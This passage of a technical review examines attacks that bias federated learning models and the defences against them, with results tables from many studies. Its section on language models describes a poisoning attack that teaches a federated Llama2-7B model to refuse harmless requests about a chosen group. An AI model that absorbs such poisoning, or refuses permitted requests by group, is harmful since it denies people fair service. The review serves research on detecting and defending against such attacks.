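Rance and Svoboda also replaced FedAvg with each of three server rules that use information from earlier rounds to adjust each step. On the census data, the attack raised the gap from 2 to 46 points with FedAdam and from −3 to 36 with FedAdaGrad, both relative to plain FedAvg without an attack. With FedYogi, the gap was already 44 points without an attack, and the attack raised it only to 52. Rance and Svoboda had not tuned the training settings for these rules, which probably explains the poor FedYogi baseline.

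The attack was weaker when the honest clients' data were non-IID, but it still produced a clear gap on CIFAR-10 at the highest level of heterogeneity tested. Non-IID data make the honest updates harder to predict, so the attacker cancels them less exactly. This problem is specific to amplification, because a client that sends an ordinary update trained on one-sided data does not need to predict the other updates. Non-IID data could help such a client, since few others may hold the examples it leaves out.

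Amplification also makes the update unusually large, and in the same experiments Krum and the trimmed mean prevented most of the added bias.

### Pairing an attribute with a class

The red vans and yellow SUVs in the first section are based on an illustration in *Biasing Federated Learning with A New Adversarial Graph Attention Network* by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023). Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), both with balanced classes, and did not include a dataset like the one in the illustration.

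The attacker in these experiments intercepts the honest clients' updates and uses them to build a malicious one. A graph attention network, which learns how strongly features relate to one another, finds patterns in the intercepted updates. A second network then generates an update that follows similar patterns but pulls the global model away from the clients' models. The malicious update also has to meet the cosine similarity limit that the server uses to screen updates. This is model poisoning, because the malicious update does not come from ordinary training on the attacker's data.

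Li and colleagues measured bias as the KL divergence between each client's model update and the global model. With five attackers, the divergence under their attack was 70.2% and 85.4% higher than under two other poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, and 60.9% and 78.6% higher on SVHN. With five honest clients, increasing the number of attackers from one to five (half of all clients) roughly tripled the divergence.

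These numbers do not measure a gap between classes or groups. A global model that differs greatly from the clients' models can still perform equally well on every class, and one that resembles them can share their biases. Li and colleagues report that the clients' test accuracy remained normal but do not break it down by class. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether pairing colours with vehicle types biases a model.

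*Un-Fair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test. Its malicious clients tie a sensitive attribute to the label, for instance by making the high earners in their data male and the low earners female. They overwrite the attribute in existing records and leave the label unchanged, so the labels are true but some of the group memberships are false. The paper nevertheless calls this label flipping. An attacker could create the same link without changing any records, by keeping only those in which sex and income already match.

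The experiments used 20 clients and compared two ways of delivering the same kind of poisoned data. In the first, either two or four clients sent ordinary updates. In the second, an attacker amplified its update to replace the global model, using the other clients' actual parameters. The table shows the demographic parity gap in percentage points with IID data. CelebA contains photos of celebrities.

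| Dataset and attribute | No attack | Data only, 2 clients | Data only, 4 clients | With amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 73.2 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 94.4 |
| COMPAS, gender | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| Adult, race | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 77.1 |
| Adult, gender | 23.6 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 36.4 |
| CelebA, gender | 23.1 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
| CelebA, age | 50.5 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 67.3 |

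Without amplification, the gap changed by less than 2 points in every case except race on COMPAS, where it rose by more. The attack may not have caused that rise, because Furth and colleagues report the same gap of 78.6 points for COMPAS with non-IID data and no attacker. With amplification, the gap grew by 9 to 21 points on COMPAS and Adult, while accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.7 points.

This is the most direct evidence that altered data alone do little when the attacker controls 10% or 20% of the clients, but the clients trained for only one pass through their data per round, which left little room for drift. Some of the gaps without an attack are far larger than in other studies of the same data, so the changes are more informative than the levels. With non-IID data and no amplification, two malicious clients raised the gender gap on COMPAS from 50.4 to 55.3 points, but four raised it only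 to 54.7, so this may be random variation.

### Selecting examples from one group

*EAB-FL*, by Meerza and Liu, describes a model poisoning attack that "does not involve manipulating the local datasets". But one of its steps is to choose which genuine, correctly labelled examples to train on, so the attack includes a distribution attack as defined in the first section. It has three stages:

1. The malicious client trains normally on all its data. This produces an honest model $\theta_b$.
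2. It estimates how each example from the privileged group affects predictions for the group it wants to harm. It keeps the most harmful ones, up to a fraction $\kappa$ of its examples from the privileged group.
3. It trains further on these examples alone, while limiting how far the model may move. The resulting model $\theta_p$ is the one it sends.

In the last stage the client minimises

$$L_{\text{bias}}(\theta_p) + \gamma \sum_i h_i\,(\Delta\theta_i)^2 + \rho\,\lVert \theta_p - \theta_b \rVert_2$$

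where $L_{\text{bias}}$ is the average loss on the selected examples. The score $h_i$ measures how much parameter $i$ matters for predictions about the privileged group, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in that parameter. The second term therefore steers the changes into parameters that the privileged group hardly needs. The third keeps the whole model close to the honest one. Both terms restrain the update, which is the opposite of amplification.

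Meerza and Liu tested the attack with non-IID data on CelebA, Adult and UTK Faces, a set of face photos. The sensitive attribute was gender for CelebA and race for the other two. The table shows the difference in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points, followed by overall accuracy.

| Selected fraction $\kappa$ | CelebA | Adult | UTK Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 23, 91% | 25, 83% | 24, 87% |
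| 0.1 | 25, 89% | 29, 82% | 27, 85% |
| 0.2 | 32, 88% | 32, 81% | 29, 85% |
| 0.4 | 41, 88% | 41, 80% | 37, 84% |
| 0.5 | 47, 76% | 45, 71% | 43, 70% |
| 0.6 | 47, 71% | 47, 70% | 44, 63% |

At $\kappa = 0.4$ the gap grew by 13 to 18 points, while accuracy fell by only 3. Above that, accuracy dropped sharply and the gap grew little more. The results suggest that which examples are selected may matter less than how many, since selecting only the most harmful tenth of the privileged group's examples had the smallest effect. But a smaller selection may also mean fewer training steps, which could also explain the smaller effect. Comparing the selected examples with a random sample of equal size from the same group would distinguish between these explanations. Meerza and Liu did not make this comparison, nor did they train on the selected examples without the two restraining terms.

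The proportion of attackers is unclear for CelebA. The results table gives each participating client a 10% chance of being malicious, but the text reports the same gap with a 30% chance. For Adult and UTK Faces, the chance was 20%.

Meerza and Liu conclude that non-IID data make the attack easier. On CelebA, EAB-FL left a gap of 41 points in the most heterogeneous setting and 35 in a nearly IID one. But uneven data also produce bias without an attacker. In the nearly IID setting, two weaker attacks left gaps of 16 and 18 points, so the gap without an attack was probably no more than 18. If so, EAB-FL added at least 17 points there, about as much as the 18 it added in the heterogeneous setting.

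One of the weaker attacks used false labels, placing examples with the opposite label close to members of the targeted group. On CelebA, this attack widened the gap by 1 point and reduced accuracy by 10, whereas EAB-FL widened the gap by 18 and reduced accuracy by 3. The comparison gives EAB-FL an advantage because the false-label attack was designed for centralised learning.

Robust aggregation gave little protection on CelebA. The gap stayed above 30 points in most tests with Krum and above 35 with SparseFed, which limits the size of updates. Two methods for detecting suspicious clients also missed the attack. Fairness methods helped somewhat more. With FairFed, which adjusts clients' weights according to their local fairness, the gap still rose from 16 to 31 points.

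An independent test found a much weaker effect. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap and colleagues ran EAB-FL on Adult with one malicious client among ten and a random split of the data. With FedAvg, the demographic parity gap was 37.1 points both with and without the attack. Meerza and Liu had used twice the share of attackers and non-IID data, and in some tests had measured a different attribute or a different form of the gap. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the large effects depend on the setting.

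### Changing the objective and leaving the data alone

Kasyap and colleagues propose an attack that uses the client's ordinary data. Instead of only minimising the loss $\ell(w)$, the malicious client minimises

$$\ell(w) - \lambda M(w)$$

where $M$ is a measure of unfairness, such as the demographic parity gap, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The client is rewarded both for accurate predictions and for treating the groups differently. When the measure has no usable gradient, the client can estimate one by changing the parameters slightly and calculating the gap again.

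The main experiments used the Adult dataset, with ten clients, 50 rounds and one pass through the local data per round. Kasyap and colleagues divided the data among the clients either randomly or by an attribute, as happens when banks serve different regions. The table shows the demographic parity gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Server rule | Random: no attacker | Random: one | Random: two | By attribute: no attacker | By attribute: one | By attribute: two |
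|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 98.6 |
| Krum | 26.7 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 32.8 | 40.3 | 98.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 35.3 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 98.3 |
| Median | 38.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 33.6 | 41.5 | 94.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 37.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 33.9 | 42.0 | 97.6 |
| FairFed | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 | 98.3 |
| FairTrade | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

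With the random split and FedAvg, one attacker added 7 points to the gap and two added 13. Accuracy was 70.8% without an attack, 72.4% with one attacker and 71.3% with two. But accuracy is a weak test here of whether the attack is hard to notice, because about three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have been more accurate than the model in the experiment.

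The attack was much stronger when the clients differed by attribute. With FedAvg, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 59.6% with one attacker and 50.3% with two. A gap of 98.6 points means the model gave nearly everyone in one group the favourable prediction and nearly everyone in the other the unfavourable one. If the attribute was sex, the accuracy is consistent with this, because predicting a high income for every man and a low income for every woman on Adult is right about half the time.

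With the random split, the gap under the four robust rules stayed below 44 points even with two attackers, compared with 49.8 under FedAvg. With data divided by attribute, these rules limited the damage from one attacker but failed almost completely against two. With the random split, Krum's gap rose more under DYN-OPT, a general poisoning attack that does not aim at bias, than under the fairness attack (14 points compared with 12). Krum passes on a single client's update, so its gap depends heavily on which client it picks.

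FairTrade, in which clients balance accuracy against fairness during local training, kept the gap below 9 points throughout. This may be partly because honest clients enforce fairness on their own clean data. In the centralised experiments on adversarial sampling, by contrast, the fairness constraint applied to a dataset that included the attacker's records, which made the model easier to attack. However, FairTrade's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8% with two attackers and data divided by attribute.

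Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, call FairTrade the strongest published defence against this type of attack, but they did not test it. Their own method gives each client a weight proportional to $\eta - F_k$, where $F_k$ is the gap in true positive rates between groups that the client reports on its local data and $\eta$ is a constant slightly above 1. The method requires every client to report honestly, and a client that holds records of only one group cannot calculate the gap.

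The effect of the optimisation attack varied widely between datasets. The table shows the demographic parity gap with FedAvg and a random split.

| Dataset | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.3 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Default | 10.8 | 12.9 | 20.1 |
| Bank | 9.9 | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| KDD | 15.0 | 18.6 | 19.3 |

Kasyap and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack increases bias by up to 90%, and Trivedi and colleagues repeat the figure. It is easy to misread because Kasyap and colleagues divide each increase by the gap after the attack instead of the gap before it, so a gap that doubles counts as an increase of 50%. The 90% in their results comes from FairTrade on KDD, where the gap rose from 0.1 points to 1.0.

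### Whether altered data are easier to detect

Kasyap and colleagues argue that attacks on the data are easier to detect than theirs because such attacks also make the model less accurate. They cite Rance and Svoboda's first attack, which reduced overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 19%, a drop that any server could detect with a few test images.

But this attack was extreme in two ways: the client dropped eight of ten classes completely, and then amplified its update until the honest clients had almost no influence. Rance and Svoboda suggest that a less one-sided dataset could make the attack subtler, though they did not test this. The two-class calculation from the theory section gives an idea of what would happen. Suppose the attacker amplifies its update enough to replace the global model with the best model for its own data, and chooses how much of that data comes from class A:

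| Share of A in the attacker's data | Gap between the classes | Overall accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 33.4 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 52.1 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 100 | 34.1 |

An attacker who used 60% A and 40% B would create a gap of nearly 10 points while lowering accuracy by half a point. The malicious update would also be less conspicuous, because the client would be multiplying a smaller difference from the honest clients by the same factor.

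Like other ways of skewing class proportions, a mild mix works only if the classes overlap, so it is more promising for predicting loans, income or reoffending than for recognising objects. Rance and Svoboda's census experiment is consistent with this, since accuracy fell much less than on CIFAR-10, but it is weak evidence because of the problem with its reported gap.

Changing the objective does not guarantee normal accuracy either. When the clients differed by attribute, the attack by Kasyap and colleagues lowered accuracy by 12.7 points with one malicious client and by 22 with two. The main advantage of changing the objective is that the attacker can optimize directly for both a larger gap and preserved accuracy, whereas someone who only picks examples has to achieve both indirectly.

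### One-sided text in language models

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) reports the closest experiment with a language model. Its attack teaches a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group. In the federated version, ten clients each fine-tuned Meta's open Llama2-7B model on 500 requests paired with answers. Each client sent the server only its changes to a small set of added parameters, and the server averaged these changes with FedAvg in each of 30 rounds.

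The malicious client trained on requests about one target, such as men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers, each paired with a refusal. To make the refusals specific to the target, Al Mamun and colleagues also built examples in which the same requests concerned another group and received a normal answer. The dataset therefore links the group to the response, much as the vehicle dataset links colour to class.

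With one malicious client in ten, the shared model refused 58.75% of requests about the target, averaged over the four targets. The demographic parity gap, here the difference in how often the model answers requests about different groups, was about 49 points. When the client also gave the refusal examples more weight in its loss, refusals rose to 66.25% and the gap to about 60 points. In both cases, the model refused fewer than 10% of unrelated requests, and its helpfulness score stayed close to normal.

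Most of the bias thus came from the data, whereas the poisoned data in Furth and colleagues' experiments had almost no effect without amplification. One likely reason is that the honest clients had few examples about the targeted groups, so their updates did little to counter the refusals in the average. On COMPAS and Adult, every honest client had records that contradicted the attacker's. Al Mamun and colleagues also offer the explanation that a model that already refuses dangerous requests needs only small changes to refuse harmless ones too.

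The honest clients still diluted the attack to some extent. In centralised training of the same model, poisoning 2% of the data produced a refusal rate of 68%, while in the federated experiment a malicious client with 10% of the data produced a lower rate. This comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different amounts of training.

This is not a distribution attack, because a refusal is a wrong answer to a harmless request, much like a false label. An attacker limited to genuine text could instead train only on favourable reviews of one company's products, or only on medical questions from one group of patients. No federated experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

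Newer work on federated language models also relies on harmful or incorrect examples. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that Llama3.1-8B became significantly less safe when 20% of the clients were malicious, and that the malicious clients' updates were easy to separate from those of honest clients. *FedLNS* (2026) considers clients that train on incorrect continuations of a text, the equivalent of label flipping for a model that predicts the next word. Genuine but one-sided text would probably have the largest effect on subjects for which the attacker holds most of the text.

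## Experiments on telling attackers from honest clients with unusual data

A client that trains only on photos of cats sends the server the same update whether its owner deliberately deleted all other photos or never took any. A defence that rejects the attacker's update will therefore also reject the honest client's. How much harm this does depends on how many clients have unusual data and whether the shared model can learn the same things from other clients.

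### Class gaps without an attacker

Skewed data widen the accuracy gap between classes even when every client is honest. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, trained models with ten clients and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes. They then had one client plant a backdoor, and later added a defence called the robust learning rate. Each cell gives overall accuracy followed by the class gap in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

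| Dataset | α | No attack | Backdoor | Backdoor with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 90.1%, gap 24 | 89.9%, gap 29 | 89.0%, gap 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 89.1%, gap 37 | 89.6%, gap 33 | 88.0%, gap 33 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 88.0%, gap 46 | 88.5%, gap 34 | 84.1%, gap 52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 76.5%, gap 29 | 75.7%, gap 35 | 74.1%, gap 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 75.2%, gap 36 | 74.6%, gap 32 | 69.4%, gap 63 |
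| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 72.3%, gap 43 | 71.8%, gap 57 | 57.1%, gap 90 |

On Fashion-MNIST, moving α from 1 to 0.25 lowered accuracy by only 2 points but widened the class gap from 24 points to 46. The 46-point figure is uncertain, because the gap had a standard deviation of 26 points across the five runs. The rise to 37 points at α = 0.5 is more reliable, with a standard deviation of 6. A class gap of 40 points measured at the server is therefore not enough to conclude that someone is attacking.

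The backdoor attacker put a small cross on 1,000 images and gave them all the same label. This had no consistent effect on the class gap. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor's success rate rose as the data became more skewed, from 64% at α = 1 to 77% at α = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was about 90% throughout.

The robust learning rate is meant to undo changes that only a few clients support. For each parameter, the server compares how many clients raised it with how many lowered it. If the difference is below a threshold, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. But honest clients that hold different classes also disagree about many parameters, so the defence undoes some of what they have learned. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.25, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 91% to 30%, but the class gap rose from 57 points to 90, which means the model recognised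 at most about 10% of the images in its worst class. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu did not run the defence without the backdoor, so the attack may account for part of the gap.

In *An Experimental Study of Class Imbalance in Federated Learning*, Xiao and Wang (2021) distinguished skew in which some classes are rare everywhere from skew in which all classes are equally common overall but each client holds only a few. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 honest clients.

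| Classes per client | All classes equally common | Four classes 50 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.5% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 58.3% | not tested |
| 2 | 41.6% | 30.7% |
| 1 | 10.3% | not tested |

With one class per client, the model did no better than guessing. Some of the loss in the last column comes from having less data, because making four classes rare removed about 40% of the training images.

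A single attacker can rarely produce imbalance on the scale that Xiao and Wang tested. Their mildest imbalance was 10 to 1, which lowered accuracy by 15 points. If a client with a tenth of the data drops four classes and fills its dataset with the other six, while the honest data stay balanced, those six classes become only about 1.2 times as common as the four in the combined data.

Conflicts between honest clients might also create bias. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that averaging client models biased in different directions can produce a shared model more biased than any of them. This is plausible for large networks because their parameters interact in complicated ways, but recent measurements of the effect among honest clients are hard to find.

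### How robust rules treat an unusual client

Suppose six clients send the values 0, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 30 for one parameter. A plain average gives 8.2, while the average of the first five is 3.8, so the last client more than doubles the result. Robust rules limit its influence in different ways:

- The median takes the middle of the sorted values, here 4.5.
- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server expects, and averages the rest. With $f = 1$ it gives 4.75.
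- Krum picks one client's update and ignores the others. Here it picks 5.
- Weak differential privacy shrinks any update above a maximum size and adds a little random noise to the average. With a maximum of 10, the average is 4.8 before the noise.

Krum makes its choice by giving each update $v_i$ a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $v_i$ among the $n$ that the server received. The update with the lowest score wins. In the example each value has three such neighbours, so the 5 scores $1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 = 9$ and the 30 scores 1,830.

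All four results are close to what the first five clients would have produced alone. This is the right outcome if the 30 comes from an attacker, but if it comes from the only hospital that treats a rare disease, the model loses most of what it could have learned from that hospital. Weak differential privacy at least preserves a third of the hospital's contribution, but the noise can hide patterns that few examples support.

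A step in the proofs of *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that this problem affects a whole family of rules. (A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all.) The rules in question guarantee that their output $A$ stays close to the average $\bar{x}_S$ of every group $S$ of $n - f$ clients, relative to the spread within that group:

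$$\left| A - \bar{x}_S \right|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} \left| x_k - \bar{x}_S \right|^2$$

Suppose seven of ten clients send 0, three send 1, and the server must tolerate three attackers. The seven values have no spread, so the right-hand side is zero and the output must be 0, whatever the value of $\kappa$. The other three clients therefore have no influence, even if all ten are honest and the correct average is 0.3.

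This argument requires the majority to agree perfectly. In practice, honest updates vary, which constrains a rule less, so measuring the harm requires experiments.

### Tests with hospital data

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured how much defending against attackers reduces performance on three medical datasets, keeping their real division among hospitals or regions. The models predict heart disease, breast cancer survival and skin lesion type. In the runs below, nobody attacks, but the server guards against one attacker and gives all clients equal weight. The figures are percentages: accuracy for heart disease, the share of patient pairs ranked in the right order for breast cancer, and average accuracy across classes for skin lesions.

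| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | cannot run | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

Centred clipping, which pulls distant updates towards a central point before averaging them, barely lowered performance. Krum lowered it by 13 points on breast cancer and 26 on skin lesions. Krum also needs at least $2f + 3$ clients to guard against $f$ attackers, so four hospitals are too few to guard against even one.

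Robust rules can discount large clients as well as small ones. On the heart data, the rules gave the least influence to Switzerland, which has only 30 patients in the training data. On the skin lesion data, they discounted the centre with 53% of all the images. The median gave this centre about half the influence it would have in an equal average, and Krum gave it none. For most rules, a client's influence depended on how far its update was from the others, and larger centres sometimes had the more distant updates.

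A median weighted by each client's number of examples picks the value that splits the total weight in half, so a client with more than half the weight decides the result alone. The largest skin centre did this even when every client was honest, and accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% with a weighted average to 43.1% with the weighted median. A client could also gain this control by overstating its number of examples.

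Malkani also separated the damage done by an attacking hospital from the loss of its honest data by training a matching model without that hospital. The attackers flipped labels or sent crafted updates. When the largest skin centre attacked, the median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, all with equal weights, lost 7.5 to 10.4 points from the missing data and only 2.3 to 3.8 from the attack itself. On the heart data, when either of the two largest hospitals attacked, these rules lost 18 to 19 points from the missing data and at most about 2 from the attack.

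Malkani did not test distribution attacks, but a hospital that withholds its data causes the first kind of loss directly. No aggregation rule can make up for that loss, because the information never reaches the server.

Robust rules can also increase the harm to the hospital that the model already serves worst. In one attack, the malicious client sent the average of the honest updates, shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter, which made its update look ordinary. On the heart data, this lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median but by only 0.3 points under a plain average.

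In *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues found similar problems with 20 simulated clients. Krum lost accuracy on skewed data even without an attacker. When malicious clients flipped labels at random in non-IID data, Krum did worse than a plain average on Fashion-MNIST, and the median and trimmed mean usually did worse on CIFAR-10.

### Robust rules against one-sided training data

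Rance and Svoboda tested three defences against their amplified attack with one-sided data. Each cell gives the accuracy under attack, then the percentage-point increase in the accuracy gap compared with the same defence and no attacker.

| Task | No defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | Weak differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 81.6%, 53.4 | 84.6%, −1.7 | 84.8%, 1.8 | 76.4%, 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.9%, 85.2 | 63.8%, 6.3 | 63.1%, 6.3 | 17.6%, 85.3 |
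| Reddit | 4.5%, 118.9 | 18.0%, −0.2 | 17.9%, 0.2 | 4.5%, 108.4 |

Krum and the trimmed mean prevented nearly all of the added bias. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack still lowered accuracy by 28 or 29 points from the roughly 92% that both rules reached without an attack. If they had rejected the malicious update in every round, accuracy should have stayed near 92%, so some of the attack probably reached the model, though it harmed the favoured classes almost as much as the others.

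Weak differential privacy failed on CIFAR-10 and Reddit. It seems to have worked on the census data, but accuracy there was only 75.7% even without an attack. A model that predicts a low income for everyone does about as well, and an attacker has little to distort in such a model.

Amplification made this attack easier to stop, because it produces an update far from all the others. One-sided data without amplification are harder to detect. In Rance and Svoboda's two-dimensional plots of models trained on MNIST, honest clients that held only zeros and ones looked much like clients planting a backdoor. Zawad and colleagues found a similar overlap when they compared cosine similarities. BadSampler also still did about half its damage, or slightly less, against Krum and the trimmed mean.

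Trivedi and colleagues argue that distance-based rules do not address attacks on fairness, because the attacker keeps both its update and the model's accuracy within the normal range. The objection is fair for mild attacks, but Rance and Svoboda's results show that these rules can stop an extreme one.

### The dilemma

Rance and Svoboda conclude that a server must either use a robust rule, which may discard honest minorities, or leave the model open to attacks on fairness. They illustrate this with a toy task in which six clients learn the logical OR of two bits (1 if either bit is 1). Five clients have only the inputs 11 and 10, and the sixth has only 11 and 01. All six clients are honest, but the server is set up to handle one attacker.

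Both Krum and the trimmed mean suppressed the sixth client's contribution, and the model misclassified the input 01. Its accuracy was 92% overall and 50% on the sixth client's data, compared with 100% on both under a plain average. Giving more weight to unusual clients would not help once the server has discarded the only update trained on 01.

The server could not have avoided this mistake by studying the updates more closely. Suppose the correct rule were instead to copy the first bit. The five clients' data would fit that rule just as well, but the sixth client's label for 01 would now be false. The server would receive exactly the same updates in both cases, so any defence that accepts the honest client must also accept the one with false labels. (Rance and Svoboda write that the other rule copies the second bit, but the argument works only with the first.)

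The argument applies to servers that have only the updates. A server with a few trusted examples of 01 could tell which rule is right. Trusted examples are less useful against a distribution attack, where every label is true. They can show that the global model performs badly on some group, but not whether a client left that group out on purpose.

With no attacker, two robust rules widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon records on the census data, Krum by 0.5 points and the trimmed mean by 2.0. The undefended attack had added 53 points, so either rule was clearly worth using. Weak differential privacy widened the gap by 51.7 points, about as much as the attack. The clients' data were IID in this test, which favours robust rules. Even so, Krum consistently ranked some honest clients on CIFAR-10 as less trustworthy than others.

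The data in Malkani's hospitals differ naturally, and the loss in performance from the defences there ranged from almost nothing with centred clipping to 26 points with Krum. But centred clipping gave less protection in some cases. When the largest region in the breast cancer data attacked, the attack lowered performance by 8.7 points under centred clipping, 3.6 under the median and 18.8 under a plain average. The severity of the dilemma therefore depends on the rule and the data.

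Rance and Svoboda also tried a server that measures how each client's model affects fairness and rejects clients that make it much worse. With this defence, their attack added only 0.3 points to the gap on CIFAR-10. Because the defence measures fairness directly, it should also work against one-sided data without amplification, provided the server has test data for the right groups.

The defence can still reject honest clients whose data would help only later. In a second toy task, exclusive OR (1 if exactly one bit is 1), only one of six clients had the input 01. With the defence, the final model got this input wrong too, and was right on 96% of all data but only 75% of that client's. The problem would probably be worse when most honest clients have data from only a few classes, because training on such data makes almost any client's model less fair in the short term.

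### Defences that allow for each client's class mix

Another approach is to compare clients only with others that hold similar data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, estimate each client's classes from its update, so the client does not have to report them. In a standard classifier, an example changes the score for class $s$ in proportion to $y_s - p_s$, where $p_s$ is the predicted probability and $y_s$ is 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class. Only the labelled class gets a positive value. The server can recover a weighted sum of these values from the last layer of the update:

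$$u_s = \sum_j (y_{j,s} - p_{j,s})\, o_j$$

Here $o_j$ is the total input to the last layer for example $j$, and it is never negative in the networks BoBa covers. A large $u_s$ suggests that the client has many examples labelled $s$.

The server then forms one group of clients per class. A client with data from several classes belongs to several groups, and BoBa balances the group sizes and the number of groups each client joins. Within each group, the server assigns each client's votes to the clients whose updates are most similar to its own. Clients with more votes get more weight in the average. BoBa also scales every update to the same length, which prevents clients from gaining influence by sending larger updates.

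Wang and colleagues tested the BoBa defense against four backdoor attacks on three image datasets, with 5 of the 50 clients malicious. The backdoors succeeded at most 0.9% of the time under BoBa, compared with up to 96% under FedAvg and 100% under Krum. Without an attack, BoBa reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FedAvg 71.1%. However, the clients' data were only mildly skewed by default, since 60% were spread evenly over all clients. BoBa also ignores a client's update if the client's trust score was below the median in the previous round. Since 90% of the clients were honest, this rule must often exclude honest ones.

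Wang and colleagues did not test a distribution attack, and BoBa would probably miss one that only skews class proportions. For example, a client that dropped eight of ten classes from its data would join the groups for the remaining two, where its update would look like those of honest clients with the same classes. They also tested an attacker that makes itself appear to have plenty of data for every class. This did not increase the attacker's influence, because BoBa limits how many groups each client can join.

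AntiFLipper, the defence by Rahman and colleagues, relies on reports instead. As described earlier, it compares the accuracy each client reports with the accuracy expected for its class mix. To do this, the server pools the clients' counts of examples and correct predictions to estimate the model's accuracy $\hat{A}_k$ on each class $k$, and then calculates

$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\, \hat{A}_k$$

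where $a_j$ is the accuracy that client $j$ reports and $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of class $k$ in its data. A clearly negative $r_j$ suggests flipped labels. A second check compares the direction of each client's last-layer update with the median of all the clients' updates.

AntiFLipper's correction for class mix kept honest clients from being excluded in an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients and severe skew (α = 0.1). A version that judged clients by their uncorrected accuracy excluded 18.3 of the 20 on average, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. AntiFLipper excluded none. Its accuracy was 54.3%, slightly below the 57.6% of a plain average, because it still gave the clients different weights.

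AntiFLipper found 23 of 24 attackers over three runs and excluded no honest clients when 40% of the clients flipped all their labels in equally skewed data. But when the attackers reported results for their original labels, it found only 1 of 24. With data this skewed, a few clients hold most of each class. If those clients are malicious, their own reports determine the accuracy the server expects of them. Honest updates also vary so much that the second check misses the attackers.

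Rahman and colleagues tested only label flipping, but one of their proofs implies that an attacker who only skews its class proportions would pass this check. The proof assumes that the server knows the model's true accuracy on each class, and that this accuracy is the same no matter which client holds the examples. Under these assumptions, a client with correct labels has an expected $r_j$ of zero whatever its class mix, so the correction that protects honest clients with unusual data also protects this attacker.

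### Fairness-aware aggregation

Some methods give more influence to clients for whom the model performs poorly. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by $F_i^q$, where $F_i$ is the global model's loss on that client's data. With $q = 1$, a client with twice the loss counts twice as much. This helps honest minorities, but an attacker would also gain influence by picking difficult examples, without sending anything false.

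Unusual data among honest clients makes large updates normal, so the server can no longer treat size as a sign of an attack. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often defences reject the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss. A filter based on size rejected 22% to 36% of these updates on average, depending on the dataset, and up to 92% under the worst attack. A filter based on class mixtures rejected at most 6% on average but caught only 14% to 37% of the malicious updates.

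FUSE, their own method, uses 20 trusted labelled examples per class to find the direction $g_c$ in which each class $c$ moves the model. If a class looks the same at every client, an honest update is approximately

$$u_i = \sum_c a_{ic}\, g_c, \qquad a_{ic} = F_i^q\, p_{ic} \ge 0$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's data. The server first rejects updates whose coefficients $a_{ic}$ add up to far more than is typical, and then those that fit no such combination well. On average, FUSE rejected at most 10% of the high-loss honest updates and 86% to nearly 100% of the malicious ones. If the server expected four attackers and there were none, it rejected more honest clients, much as the theory of robust rules would suggest.

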